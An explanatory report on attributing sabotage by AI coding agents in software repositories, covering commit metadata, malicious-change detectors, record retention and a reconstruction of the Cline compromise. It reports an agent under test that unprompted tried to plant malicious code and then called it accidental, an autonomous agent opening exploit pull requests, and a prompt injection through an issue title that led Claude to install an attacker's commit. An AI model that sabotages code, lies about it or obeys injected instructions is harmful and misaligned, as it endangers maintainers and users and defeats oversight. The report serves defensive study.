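# Forensic attribution of sabotage by AI coding agents in software repositories

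## What investigators ask and what a repository can tell them

Forensic attribution uses the traces an attack left to establish who carried it out. Software sabotage is a change made to cause harm, such as a backdoor, and many of its traces are in the repository, which stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. Investigators learned to read such traces by pursuing human intruders, especially those working for states. Since 2025, their suspects have also included coding agents, which are language models that use tools to read a repository, edit files, run commands and submit changes with little human input. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that by October 2025, between 15% and 19% of projects on GitHub, the most widely used code-hosting site, showed traces of a coding agent.

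Suppose a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, finds that a change titled "update test data", accepted three weeks ago, also copies login keys to an unknown server. The repository records a name, an email address and a date for the change. This discovery raises five questions.

1. Is the change malicious? A backdoor can look just like a bug, and a saboteur has every reason to call it one. In July 2026 an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried, unprompted, to get malicious code into a public project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and when a GitHub user exposed the code the agent called it an accidental inclusion, as the news site The Record reported.
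2. Did a person or an agent write it? Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, describe a dispute over an open-source media player. A contributor submitted a change that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and the maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor admitted only to autocompletion. The commits carried no agent mark, and the available evidence does not settle who was right.
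3. Which agent product wrote it, and which model was running inside? The two can vary separately, since the settings that Anthropic documents for its agent Claude Code let a user swap the model underneath.
4. Which session produced it, and who was the operator? A session is one run of an agent. The operator is the person or organisation that started the run and set its task. Four products (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot) made up more than 80% of the adoption that Robbes and colleagues saw, so a correct product name still leaves an enormous crowd of possible operators.
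5. Did the operator order the sabotage, did someone hijack the agent, or did the agent choose it? Hijacking usually means prompt injection: an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covered a demonstration by Mozilla's AI-security programme 0DIN, in which a repository that looked harmless exposed Claude Code to this kind of attack.

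Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide the investigation of ordinary intrusions into tactical work on how the intrusion happened, operational work on the attacker's profile, and strategic work on who is responsible and why. They expect uncertainty to grow from one level to the next. With human intruders, though, it is fairly easy to infer the motive from who carried out the intrusion. Officers who break into foreign networks from a military building during office hours are presumably doing their job. An agent that submits a change under a developer's name may be carrying out the wishes of that developer, of a stranger who planted text in a file, or of nobody.

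### How a change gets into a repository

Most projects keep their history in Git, a version-control system that stores it as a chain of commits. Each commit records a change to the files, along with a message, an author, a committer and two dates. The handbook *Pro Git*, quoted in the mailing-list thread *The difference between author and committer?*, defines the author as whoever originally wrote the work and the committer as whoever last applied it. A maintainer who applies a patch sent by email becomes the committer, as does anyone who later rebases the commit (rebuilds it on top of a different part of the history).

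Git does not verify the name, email address or dates in a commit. It takes the name and email address from settings on the machine that makes the commit, and Git's *Date Formats* describes how the person at that machine can supply the author and committer dates, including their time-zone offsets. A hosting service such as GitHub keeps separate platform records that the commit's author does not set, such as the time it received an upload.

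A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a project, with a description and a discussion attached. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, creates a branch (a parallel line of history), opens a draft pull request, does the work and then asks the person who delegated the task to review it (GitHub, *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles*, 2025).

Commit messages can end in trailers, structured lines that software can read. The most relevant here is "Co-authored-by:", which credits a second author, whom GitHub displays beside the first. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author fields and these trailers for the names of known agents. The search ignored case because agents capitalize the trailer inconsistently, and it found 48,563 agent commits in 1,219 repositories.

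Robbes and colleagues define an agent as a language model running in a loop towards a goal, with access to tools. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model the task and the list of tools. It runs any tool calls in the model's reply (sometimes after asking the user for permission), appends the results and queries the model again, until the model replies that the task is complete. Some harnesses have a special tool for committing, but more commonly the agent runs Git from the command line, as a developer would. Git has no field that records whether an agent or a developer ran it.

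### Bot accounts and developers' accounts

Agents submit work in one of two ways, and the choice largely decides how much an investigator can read straight off the commit.

Some agents have their own accounts. Copilot appears as the author of its commits, with the human who assigned the task as co-author, and since March 2026 each commit has carried a trailer that links to the full session logs, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Two weeks after announcing the trailer, GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026) that the agent now signs its commits cryptographically, which lets the site mark them as verified. An investigator can more or less read the answers to questions two, three and four from such a commit, though the model's name may be missing.

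Other agents work under the developer's account. Claude Code by default adds a line that names the tool and a co-author trailer that names the model, but Anthropic lets users reword both or leave them out. Robbes and colleagues also found projects whose written guidance forbids agents to sign commits under any circumstances. More than 40% of the projects where they found signs of agent use had no marker on any commit, though some of those projects may have set up an agent and hardly used it.

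The best count of agent commits hidden under developers' accounts comes from a project whose true authorship is known. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) describes an effort to translate a theorem from quantum complexity theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Language-model sessions produced all 2,778 commits, but Git records 2,314 of them (83.3%) under human accounts. Only 788 (28.4%) carry any agent mark, including 464 under agent-named accounts and 324 with a human author and an agent trailer. There is no sign that anyone meant to hide the agents' involvement. Early on, the agents ran in developers' own terminals and used whatever Git identity was set on the machine, and the team configured bot identities and trailers only later.

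Even when coding agents leave marks, they leave them in different places. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, looked up registered bot addresses for agents such as OpenHands (7,972 commits), searched message text for phrases such as "Generated by Replit" (385,668 commits), and scanned author names for a suffix that Aider adds (25,215 commits by 355 developers). A search for only one kind of mark would miss most of the others.

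A commit is only the end product. As Robbes and colleagues point out, the repository normally lacks the prompt that started the work, unless someone assigned the agent a written issue that served as the prompt. It also doesn't show how closely a human supervised the agent or whether a human edited the result. Several agents do keep a session transcript, a log of instructions, reasoning, commands and outputs. Question five depends on this transcript more than on anything in the code, but the transcript is usually stored on the developer's machine or the vendor's servers, not in the repository.

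### Three signals from state intrusions

When labels are missing or suspect, investigators use indirect signals instead. Three of these come from investigations of state-backed intruders, and Rid and Buchanan give examples of each.

Working hours are the most intuitive clue. When US prosecutors indicted five officers of China's People's Liberation Army in 2014, they noted that the intruders' remote-control infrastructure was off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Its active hours matched the business day in Shanghai. The security firm CrowdStrike attributed another campaign to Russia largely because most of the malware's compile times fell within Russian working hours. Analysts of the XZ Utils backdoor, which came to light in a widely used compression library in 2024, tried a similar analysis of commit dates. The inference depends on a human who sleeps and, ideally, keeps regular working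 hours.

Style covers the small choices people make without thinking. In the Careto spyware, Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found names that included Spanish slang it thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. The machines that built Careto also had Spanish language settings, although its control servers were in countries from Malaysia to the Czech Republic. Stylometry, which identifies an author from measurable habits of writing or coding, applies the same idea to program code. It assumes that the habits are stable and belong to one person, or at least to a small group.

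Tooling helps identify attackers because they dislike rebuilding what they already have. Researchers tied the spyware Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, because the two programs shared key modules whose code was not widely available. Rid and Buchanan note that other modules are so common in intrusions that they hardly help to identify anyone.

These assumptions hold only partly for agents. An agent's commit times reflect when someone launched it or when a schedule triggered it. An agent in a developer's terminal may still keep roughly that developer's hours, but one that works unattended need not keep anyone's. Agents do have fairly strong habits. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) distinguishes five agent products largely by how they write commit messages and lay out pull requests. But those habits belong to the product and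 the model, so every other customer's agent shares them. Tool reuse can also leave distinctive marks, but anyone can buy the tool, so as evidence it is closer to the common modules than to Stuxnet. Style and tooling may therefore still help with question three, but they help much less with question four, where they worked well for human suspects.

These signals were only ever meant to support other evidence. Rid and Buchanan recommend working patterns and language clues as corroboration, but warn that working patterns are easy to fake and that language clues are relatively easy to plant in a sophisticated false flag, an operation designed to make investigators blame someone else. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a practitioner's guide, lists tooling and identity traces alongside the victim, the intent behind the targeting, the attacker's methods and the infrastructure. The Moonlight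 Maze thefts from US agencies, discovered in 1998, were the first large state-on-state intrusion on record. Investigators needed intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead photographs of suspect buildings before they could name the Russian government with reasonable confidence.

### What a detector's score is worth

Much of the evidence about agent authorship comes from detectors, programs that give each commit a score and flag those above some threshold. Horikawa and colleagues tested several on 2.7 million commits after masking the agents' signatures. Their best one weighs the words in the message and the code. Scaled down to 10,000 commits, its results look like this:

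| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are of the kind sought, before any test: 590 in 10,000, or 5.9%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 293 of 590, about 50%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 293 of 883, about 33%. Two flags in three fall on commits labelled human. (Some of those may really be unmarked agent work, since "human" in this dataset means only that a commit carries no recognised sign of AI assistance or automation. The true precision could be somewhat better.)

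AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random agent commit above a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a commit. This detector has an AUC of 0.859 and a precision of one in three. These figures are compatible because precision depends heavily on how rare agent commits are, while AUC does not.

For a single suspicious commit, the useful quantity is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. The detector flags 49.7% of agent commits and 6.3% of human ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 8 in favour of an agent. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. At the base rate, the odds that an agent wrote the commit rise from about 1 to 16 to roughly 1 to 2, which matches the 33% precision. If other evidence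 had already made an agent as likely as not, the same flag would raise the probability to about 89%. For something that occurs once in 10,000 commits, as sabotage plausibly might, evidence of the same strength raises the probability only to about 1 in 1,250.

The same arithmetic applies to a missing agent mark. In the Lean project, 71.6% of the agents' commits had none. Even if human commits never carry such a mark, its absence has a likelihood ratio of only about 0.72 for an agent, which barely changes the odds. An investigator can multiply the ratios from several signals only when the signals are independent for a given author, and a long commit message and a long pull-request description from the same verbose model are close to being one piece of evidence.

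## Finding a malicious change in the first place

Attribution starts when someone notices that a change is malicious, which so far has taken a good deal of luck. A Microsoft engineer found the XZ Utils backdoor while investigating why remote logins used so much processor time (Nealon, *Beneath the Mask*, 2025). *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that practitioners at an industry meeting on supply-chain security knew of no reliable automated way to detect malicious commits and relied on human review.

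Reviewing every change closely takes a lot of time, so several research groups have tried using anomaly detection to find commits that are unusual given the project's history. This method works mostly on metadata and doesn't consider what the code does.

### How a detector scores a commit

Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *Anomalicious*, built a tool that never reads the code. It computes five factors for each commit:

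- **Size and shape.** The tool counts lines added and removed, files added, removed, modified and renamed, and the number of file types involved.
- **Sensitive files.** These include build scripts, configuration files and executables, which can carry an attack without any change to the program's source.
- **File history.** The tool checks whether the author has touched these files before, and how much of the earlier work on them was the author's.
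- **Contributor trust.** This combines the age of the account, the number of commits, the time since the first one, the share made on a single day, the share of rejected pull requests and whether the GitHub username is identifiable.
- **Rejected pull requests** linked to the commit.

The tool treats a size count as an outlier if it is two or more standard deviations from the mean, and it calculates one mean for the whole repository and another for each author. It then applies seven rules to the factors and scores the commit by the proportion of rules it breaks. If the score reaches a threshold, the tool flags the commit and lists the reasons.

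Its report on event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, covers a 2018 commit in which a contributor whom the owner had given extra privileges added a malicious dependency. The commit modified three files, compared with an average of 1.31 for that author, and two of its files were sensitive, so it broke one-third of the rules. It did not break the trust rule, because the attacker counted as a trusted contributor.

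Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues (2023) objected in *Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories* that hand-written rules catch only what their writers thought of. Their detector instead learns what normal development looks like. It represents a repository as a graph linking commits, developers, files, functions and branches. Each node has measurements, including the hour and weekday of a commit, the words of its message and a few statistics about the code. A neural network converts each node and its surroundings into a point in an abstract space, and training pulls the points for normal activity towards a common centre. A commit's score is its distance from that centre, with one standard deviation as the threshold. Because real backdoors are scarce, the researchers calibrated the model on artificial anomalies, such as copies of real commits with the author, date or message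 swapped.

A 2021 attack on the programming language PHP motivates the approach. An intruder impersonated a maintainer and committed a backdoor labeled as a typo fix. The commit came at about 6 a.m., while the maintainer's previous 20 commits to the main branch had all come after 6 p.m.

### Tests on known malicious commits

Gonzalez and colleagues ran Anomalicious on 15 repositories that each contained a known malicious commit. It flagged 114 of 2,347 commits (4.9%), including eight of the 15 malicious ones. The paper's abstract gives a much lower flag rate, under 1% for most repositories, but that comes from a separate run on 100 JavaScript packages with no known malware. In that run, a commit had to break half the rules to be flagged, rather than a third. At that stricter threshold, the tool would have missed the event-stream commit. Because the two runs used different settings, the catch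 rate from one can't be paired with the flag rate from the other.

Even the tool's detection of eight of the 15 cases needs some discounting, because the researchers chose its thresholds by trying several on these same repositories. The sample also had little variety. Thirteen of the 15 repositories were infected with the same malware, Octopus Scanner, which copies itself into projects on a developer's machine so that the developer commits it unknowingly. The tool rated the author as trusted in all seven cases it missed.

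Ganz and colleagues tested their detector on 19 repositories with 6,656 commits. It found 15 of the 19 attacks and wrongly flagged a reported 0.70% of harmless commits. The code for Anomalicious was not public, so they wrote their own version of its rules and ran it on the same data. That version found five attacks and wrongly flagged 3.96% of harmless commits.

The learned detector is clearly better than the rules, but its result of 15 attacks found out of 19 overstates how well it works. Six of the repositories contain only one commit, the malicious one. In three other tiny projects, the detector flagged at least half of the harmless commits along with the malicious one. Among the eight projects with more than 90 commits, it found four attacks and missed four. In two of those it missed, a maintainer had planted the code, so the author's identity gave little sign of an attack.

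Nealon looked for suspicious people instead of suspicious commits. The search covered 1,996 contributors to XZ Utils and 19 similar projects, and its targets were relative newcomers who had merged their own pull requests without review. Forty people had merged their own work this way, and successive filters on how long they had been around cut the list to four. One was "Jia Tan", the persona behind the XZ backdoor. The other three had innocent explanations. For example, one had taken over as principal maintainer after meeting the previous one in person. A list of four is short enough to check by hand. But Nealon derived the criteria from accounts of the XZ attack and tightened them after seeing the results, so finding Jia Tan doesn't show that the search would find the next case.

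### If one commit in 10,000 is malicious

Nobody knows how common sabotage is. Suppose that one commit in 10,000 is malicious, and that the detector of Ganz and colleagues performs exactly as published, catching 79% of malicious commits and flagging 0.70% of harmless ones. Over a million commits, the result would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious commits | 79 | 21 | 100 |
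| Harmless commits | 6,999 | 992,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 7,078 | 992,922 | 1,000,000 |

Only 79 of the 7,078 flagged commits (1.1%) are malicious. In the published test, 24% of the flags were correct, because about one in 350 commits was malicious.

The true figure may be worse. Weighting the paper's false-alarm rate for each project by the project's number of commits gives an overall rate of about 2.3%, not 0.70%. At that rate, about one flag in 300 would be correct.

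At this base rate, a detector that catches 79% of malicious commits could flag only one in about 12,700 harmless commits if half of its flags are to be correct. A metadata flag is therefore poor grounds for an accusation, but it can still be a decent way to choose which commits to review. At the published rates, a team that read only the flagged commits would read 0.7% of all commits, including 79% of the malicious ones.

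### Why agents weaken the outlier test

An outlier test needs a stable baseline of normal behaviour, and coding agents make that baseline less clear. *Can You Trust the Commit?*, Shree's talk on these two detectors, gives the hypothetical example of a 2,000-line commit, which stands out in a repository where a typical commit has about 20 lines but is unremarkable for a contributor who typically submits 1,500. An agent with its own account can easily be such a contributor.

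If the agent works under a developer's account, the account's history mixes the habits of both. Suppose the developer's commits average 20 lines with a standard deviation of 30, so a cutoff two standard deviations above the average is 80 lines. The agent then starts writing half of the account's commits, and its commits average 500 lines with a standard deviation of 400. The account's average rises to 260 lines and its standard deviation to about 370, which moves the cutoff to about 1,000 lines. A malicious commit of 900 lines would have stood out before the agent arrived, but it now falls below the cutoff, regardless of who wrote it.

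Unusual commit times also lose their value as a warning sign when agents commit at all hours. The 6 a.m. commit to PHP was odd for a maintainer who committed in the evening. If that maintainer had been running agents overnight, it would have looked like another agent commit.

New agent accounts cause the opposite problem, since they have no history to depart from. The file-history rules in Anomalicious do not apply to an author's first commit. The trust rules do, and under them an author is less trusted for having started recently, made few commits and made most of them on one day. A harmless agent fits that description on its first day. Where a vendor runs one account for all its customers, the account's history in a project mixes the tasks of every developer who has used it, so it is a poor guide to what any one of them would normally request.

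Checking which files a commit changes should lose less accuracy, because a build script is sensitive whoever edits it. In the Anomalicious test, 14 of the 15 malicious commits touched a sensitive file. However, so did about three quarters of the 34 commits that the tool flagged in Angular.js, a web framework with no known malicious commits. Most of those 34 were routine maintenance. Both sets of test attacks predate today's coding agents, so we can only infer how much accuracy the detectors would lose on projects that use agents heavily.

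Some agents are malicious, so it might seem simpler to treat any agent's involvement as a warning sign. Sun's *Spotting CI/CD misconfigurations before the bots do* describes a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw that introduced itself as an "autonomous security research agent". In March 2026 it spent a week opening pull requests designed to exploit badly configured build systems in open-source projects.

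Agent authorship is evidence of malice only if agents write a larger share of malicious commits than of harmless ones, and a few known incidents cannot establish that. In the data of Horikawa and colleagues, agents wrote 5.9% of all commits. If they also wrote 5.9% of malicious commits, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and authorship would carry no information about malice. If they instead wrote half of all malicious commits, which no evidence supports, the ratio would be about 8.5, and a commit known to come from an agent would have roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of being malicious. The ratio falls as agents take over more ordinary work.

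### Reading the code and running it

The alternative is to examine the change itself. Human reviewers do stop some attacks. Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* describes how a GitHub user exposed the AISI agent's malware after running it in an isolated container. Such cases don't show how often reviewers catch attacks, because the attacks they miss mostly stay unknown. Ganz and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many contributions to open-source projects get no review at all.

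Automated tools can also look for malicious changes by running the code. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, which builds on fuzzing, a way of testing a program with a stream of automatically varied inputs. For each input, Lily records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm when an input makes the new version produce a combination of requests that that version had not produced on a stock of earlier test inputs and that the old version does not produce on the same input.

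One test case was vsFTPd, a file-transfer server in which a real attacker had hidden a backdoor. A username containing a smiley face gave the attacker full control of the machine. When the fuzzer generated such a username, the server did things it had never done before, and Lily narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

Lily caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on 13 commits with planted backdoors, with 20 runs per commit. It raised a false alarm in 0.2% of runs on 432 harmless commits. When only one of the two conditions was applied, the false alarm rate rose to between 10% and 14%. The main weakness is that fuzzing misses much of the changed code. In a sample of commits, ten minutes of fuzzing exercised only about 32% of it on average. The XZ backdoor hid behind a cryptographic check that random inputs would almost never pass.

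Language models can read code that a fuzzer does not reach. Datadog, a monitoring and security company, uses a model to review nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for signs of malice. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.03% and a balanced accuracy above 93.5% in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes cleared, so these figures imply that the model catches about 87% or more of malicious changes.

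The last column below repeats the calculation for one malicious change in 10,000.

| Detector | Basis | Caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalicious rules, as re-run by Ganz and colleagues | Metadata | 26% | 3.96% | 1 in 1,500 |
| Ganz and colleagues | Mostly metadata | 79% | 0.70% | 1 in 90 |
| Kokkonis and colleagues | Running the code | 90% | 0.2% | 1 in 23 |
| Lamb and colleagues | A model reading the code | 87% | 0.03% | 1 in 4 |

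Each group chose its own attacks, except for the two detectors that Ganz and colleagues compared directly, so the table supports only a rough ranking. The bottom row is also a company's account of its own product. Lamb and colleagues describe a test set of hundreds of pull requests, which is too few to establish a rate of three in 10,000. Still, there is a wide gap between the methods that use metadata and those that examine code. The methods that examine code also do not need the author to have regular habits, but they still have trouble with large changes. Most of Lily's false alarms came from huge merges, and Datadog's reviewer was less accurate on large changes until the team split them into pieces.

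Datadog later added a second stage, in which a stronger model investigates any change that looks suspicious on a first reading. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues report in *From single pull requests to full software packages* that this cut false alarms from 17 to zero on 690 test changes. That is an improvement, but zero in 690 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

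The second stage also looks up the author. The first reading of a pull request from hackerbot-claw found a hidden command that would download and run an outside program. The second stage then found that the account was seven days old and had no followers. The hidden command was enough to show that the change was malicious. The account details were weaker evidence, because many harmless new agent accounts would fit the same description.

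Catch rates are lower on harder tests. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 working attacks on ten real projects and tested six combinations of reviewing tool and model on them. Even when the whole attack was in one pull request, the best combination detected about four fifths of the attacks and the weakest fewer than half. Detection rates fell when ordinary work surrounded the attack. The best combination used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not the strongest model available.

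For *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) made about 1,000 malicious pull requests by reversing real security fixes, and gave each one a deceptive description. As reviewers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most of them, while weaker models rejected far fewer. But the set contains no harmless pull requests, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) mixes 50 harmless pull requests with 89 malicious ones. It also checks whether the reviewer names the actual vulnerability, since a reviewer can reject a bad change for an irrelevant reason.

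A reviewer who finds the vulnerability may still not recognise it as sabotage. In one PRWeaver case, a model correctly described both halves of an attack on a "trust this browser" feature, but took them for a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience and reported no problem. In the SEVRA-BENCH test, Claude Opus 4.7 explicitly called the submission deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews, and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1%. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) reports that practitioners at an industry meeting concluded they could infer a commit's intent only from its outcomes. The outcome is usually enough to show intent when code copies login keys to an unknown server, but a deleted security check could be either sabotage or a mistake.

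## Securing the records and sorting them by who could have written them

By the time someone finds a malicious change, the records that could explain it are already disappearing. Some expire on a schedule, and others last only until an attacker or a maintainer doing routine cleanup deletes them. The saboteur may also have written some of the records, so they don't all deserve the same trust. An investigator therefore needs to know how long each record will last and who could have written it.

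### What disappears first

Every organisation on GitHub has an audit log, which lists what each account did. According to GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization*, the log keeps Git events, such as pushes (uploads of commits), for only seven days. This is the shortest deadline in GitHub's documentation. Exports of these events leave out anything that began in a web browser or through GitHub's programming interfaces, so they will not include a merge that a maintainer made by clicking a button or a commit that an agent created through the interface instead of pushing it with Git.

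Other audit-log entries last 180 days, but the log shows only the past three months unless the reader asks for more. Entries give the account, action, time and country, and optionally the network address. An owner can filter the log for Copilot's actions, but not for those of an agent that works under a developer's account. According to GitHub's *What are audit logs?*, organisations that host GitHub on their own servers keep entries indefinitely by default.

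Only an organisation's owners can read its audit log. Everyone else depends on a public feed of events, such as pushes, forks (copies of a repository under another account), issues and comments, in public repositories. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for events*, the feed includes at most 300 events from the past 30 days, and new events can take up to six hours to appear. GitHub used to allow 90 days. A busy project can reach the 300-event limit long before the 30-day limit. For Cline, a coding tool that attackers compromised in February 2026, investigators collected 1,640 events from the first 18 days of that month. At that rate, 300 events cover little more than three days.

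Attacks often stay hidden until records kept for seven or 30 days have expired. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced an attack on widely used GitHub build components to November 2024. Nobody noticed the attack until months later, when those records of its first steps would have been gone.

Three kinds of record have no single deadline:

- Build logs come from the automated jobs that test and release the software. The repository's settings determine how long they last.
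- Package registries keep a record of each published version. Cline's team marked the malicious version as deprecated, so investigators could still read its record the next day.
- An agent's local files and session transcript may last only until someone deletes them or a temporary machine shuts down, so an investigator should ask for them on the first day. Some companies already keep copies: *Sharing Claude transcripts* describes an internal archive of Claude Code sessions.

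### Who writes each record

| Record | Who writes it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's local files and session transcript | The agent's software, usually on a machine that the operator controls | No fixed period |
| Git events in the audit log | The platform | 7 days |
| Public events: account, time, branch, commit hashes | The platform | 30 days, at most 300 events |
| Other audit-log entries: account, action, time, country, sometimes network address | The platform | 180 days; indefinitely by default on self-hosted GitHub |
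| Build logs | The platform writes the steps and times; the code that runs can write the output | Depends on the repository's settings |
| Text of issues, comments and pull requests | The author; the platform adds the account and time | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| Branch history: which commits a branch contains | Anyone who can push to the branch | Until the next force-push |
| Commit: names, email addresses, dates, time zone, message | The author | As long as someone has a copy |
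| Package-registry record | The registry writes the account and time; the publisher supplies the files and build details | As long as the registry keeps the entry |
| Public archives of GitHub events | A third party, which copies what the platform published | Years; the Cline investigators searched back to 2024 |

"Author" here means the person or agent that made the commit or wrote the text. Git does not verify dates, so it accepts even absurd ones. In May 2026, a group calling itself TeamPCP released the source code of its malware in three commits dated 1 January 2099 (Datadog Security Labs, *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, 2026).

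Platform records can limit the range of possible dates for a commit, whatever date its author claims. A commit must exist before anyone can upload it, so the author made it no later than the upload time. Each commit also contains the hash of its parent, a fingerprint computed from the parent's contents, so it must have been made after its parent. A claimed date outside these limits is false, but one within them may be false too, and the limits can be weeks apart if the author kept the commit on a laptop before uploading it.

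A platform record connects an action to an account but doesn't establish who used the account, because someone who steals a valid login key leaves the same entry as its owner. A third-party archive can establish that a certain text was posted from an account at a certain time, and whoever controls the account can't change that copy later, but the text may be a lie.

### What a force-push removes and what survives

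In Git, a branch is a name that points to a commit. Each commit records the hashes of its parent commits, which lead back to the start of the project. Changing an old commit changes its hash, and therefore the hash of every commit built on it.

Suppose a branch consists of commits A, B, C and D, and C contains a backdoor. The attacker makes a clean replacement, C′, builds a new D′ on top of it and uploads both. Git normally rejects such an upload because D′ does not descend from D, but a force-push overrides this check and points the branch at D′. Anyone who opens the branch then sees A, B, C′ and D′. The dates may not reveal the change, since the attacker can copy the old ones onto the new commits. Maintainers also rewrite history for innocent reasons, and rebasing altered some of the dates in XZ.

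The old commits usually survive for a while. GitHub's public event for the push records the hash of the branch's tip before and after, here D and D′. No field marks the push as forced, but an investigator can tell because D is not an ancestor of D′. GitHub will often still supply D to anyone who requests it by hash, and D leads back to C. On GitHub's public site, the event contains little besides those hashes. On the self-hosted version of GitHub, it also lists each commit's author, email address and message, according to GitHub's *Puntos de conexión de la API de REST para eventos*.

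Other copies may exist on the machines of developers who downloaded the branch earlier. Git on those machines also keeps a reflog, a local list of the commits each branch has pointed to. Forks and pull requests may hold copies too. McCarthy (2025), in a talk on GitHub forensics at the Black Hat Europe conference, pointed out that the commits in a pull request are available in the repository even before anyone merges it.

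A freshly downloaded copy of a repository is a poor place to look for signs of a force-push, because it contains only commits that are still reachable from a branch, tag or other reference, and its reflog starts at the moment of download. In the Cline investigation, an AI agent downloaded the whole repository, found that all 28,988 commits belonged to existing branches, tags or pull requests, and concluded that nobody had hidden commits or force-pushed. The agent would have found the same thing if someone had force-pushed the day before, so the result has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

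An ordinary deletion is much easier to undo. Cline's team removed the vulnerable automation from its repository with a new commit, so the old files remained in earlier commits.

Issues and comments are not part of the Git history, so once someone deletes them, outside copies become the main source. The most useful is GH Archive, a public project that stores GitHub's feed of public events and lets anyone search it by account, repository or date. In the Cline case, however, it had no record of build runs or of gists, which are short files that users share on GitHub outside any project. The Wayback Machine saves only the web pages it happens to visit, and it did not visit the malicious package's page during the relevant eight hours.

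### Rebuilding the Cline compromise

On 17 February 2026, someone published version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that the user had not asked for. The security researcher Michael Bargury investigated the next day with RAPTOR, a set of forensic agents that run on Claude Code. Bargury published the findings in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) and the full session log as *Claude Code transcript* (2026).

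The likely cause had been public since 9 February, when *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) described a flaw in how Cline used Claude to answer new issues on GitHub. The system copied each issue's title into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore use a title to instruct Claude to install a package of their choosing. That package could then tamper with a store of files shared with Cline's nightly release job, which held the keys for publishing new versions.

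The npm record narrowed the search. It listed Cline's own account, clinebotorg, as the publisher of version 2.3.0, but the package came from a file on somebody's machine. The next genuine version came from GitHub's build system, with a statement of its origin attached. Cline's repository had no version 2.3.0, and its releases went from 2.2.3 to 2.4.0. An investigator who searched only the repository's commits would have found nothing wrong.

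The remaining records produced this sequence (times are in UTC):

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent that answers issues | Commit |
| 2 January 2026, 03:45 | The account gcbrun forks Cline and starts testing | GH Archive |
| 28 January, 03:39 | The account glthub-actions forks Cline | GH Archive |
| 28 January, 03:41 | glthub-actions makes a commit with a malicious install script | Commit, recovered by its hash |
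| 28 January, 03:51 | glthub-actions opens issue 8904, whose title tells Claude to install that commit | GH Archive |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way | Build logs |
| 9 February, 23:42 | Cline removes the agent, after Khan's post | Pull request |
| 17 February, 11:26 | clinebotorg publishes version 2.3.0 | npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes version 2.4.0 | npm |

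By the time Bargury looked, issue 8904 and the account glthub-actions had disappeared from GitHub. GH Archive still had the issue's original title and a version from five and a half minutes later, titled "user error".

The original title contained the full hash of the malicious commit. GitHub still supplied that commit through Cline's repository, even though it had only ever belonged to the attacker's fork. According to the *Claude Code transcript*, the investigation recovered four such commits, made between 28 and 30 January. The archived title also helps to authenticate the first of them. A hash depends on a commit's contents, so the commit that GitHub supplied in February must be the one named in the title, and it must have existed by 03:51 on 28 January, regardless of any date recorded inside it.

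The script in those commits downloaded another script from a gist, which had also disappeared. Bargury's list of evidence marks one gist as recovered, but the commits preserve only its address, so it is unknown what the attacker's script did on Cline's systems.

There is also no public transcript of Claude's run on issue 8904. Khan tested a copy of the repository with extra logging switched on, and Claude ran the install command in every attempt, so it very plausibly did the same for the attacker. In Cline's build logs, the clean-up step of several nightly jobs had no output. Khan recognised this as a side effect of Cacheract, a tool that Khan had written and published to demonstrate tampering with stored files. The missing output suggests that someone tampered with Cline's stored files, but Khan could not tell whether they had got in through the issue.

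### How the researcher became the suspect

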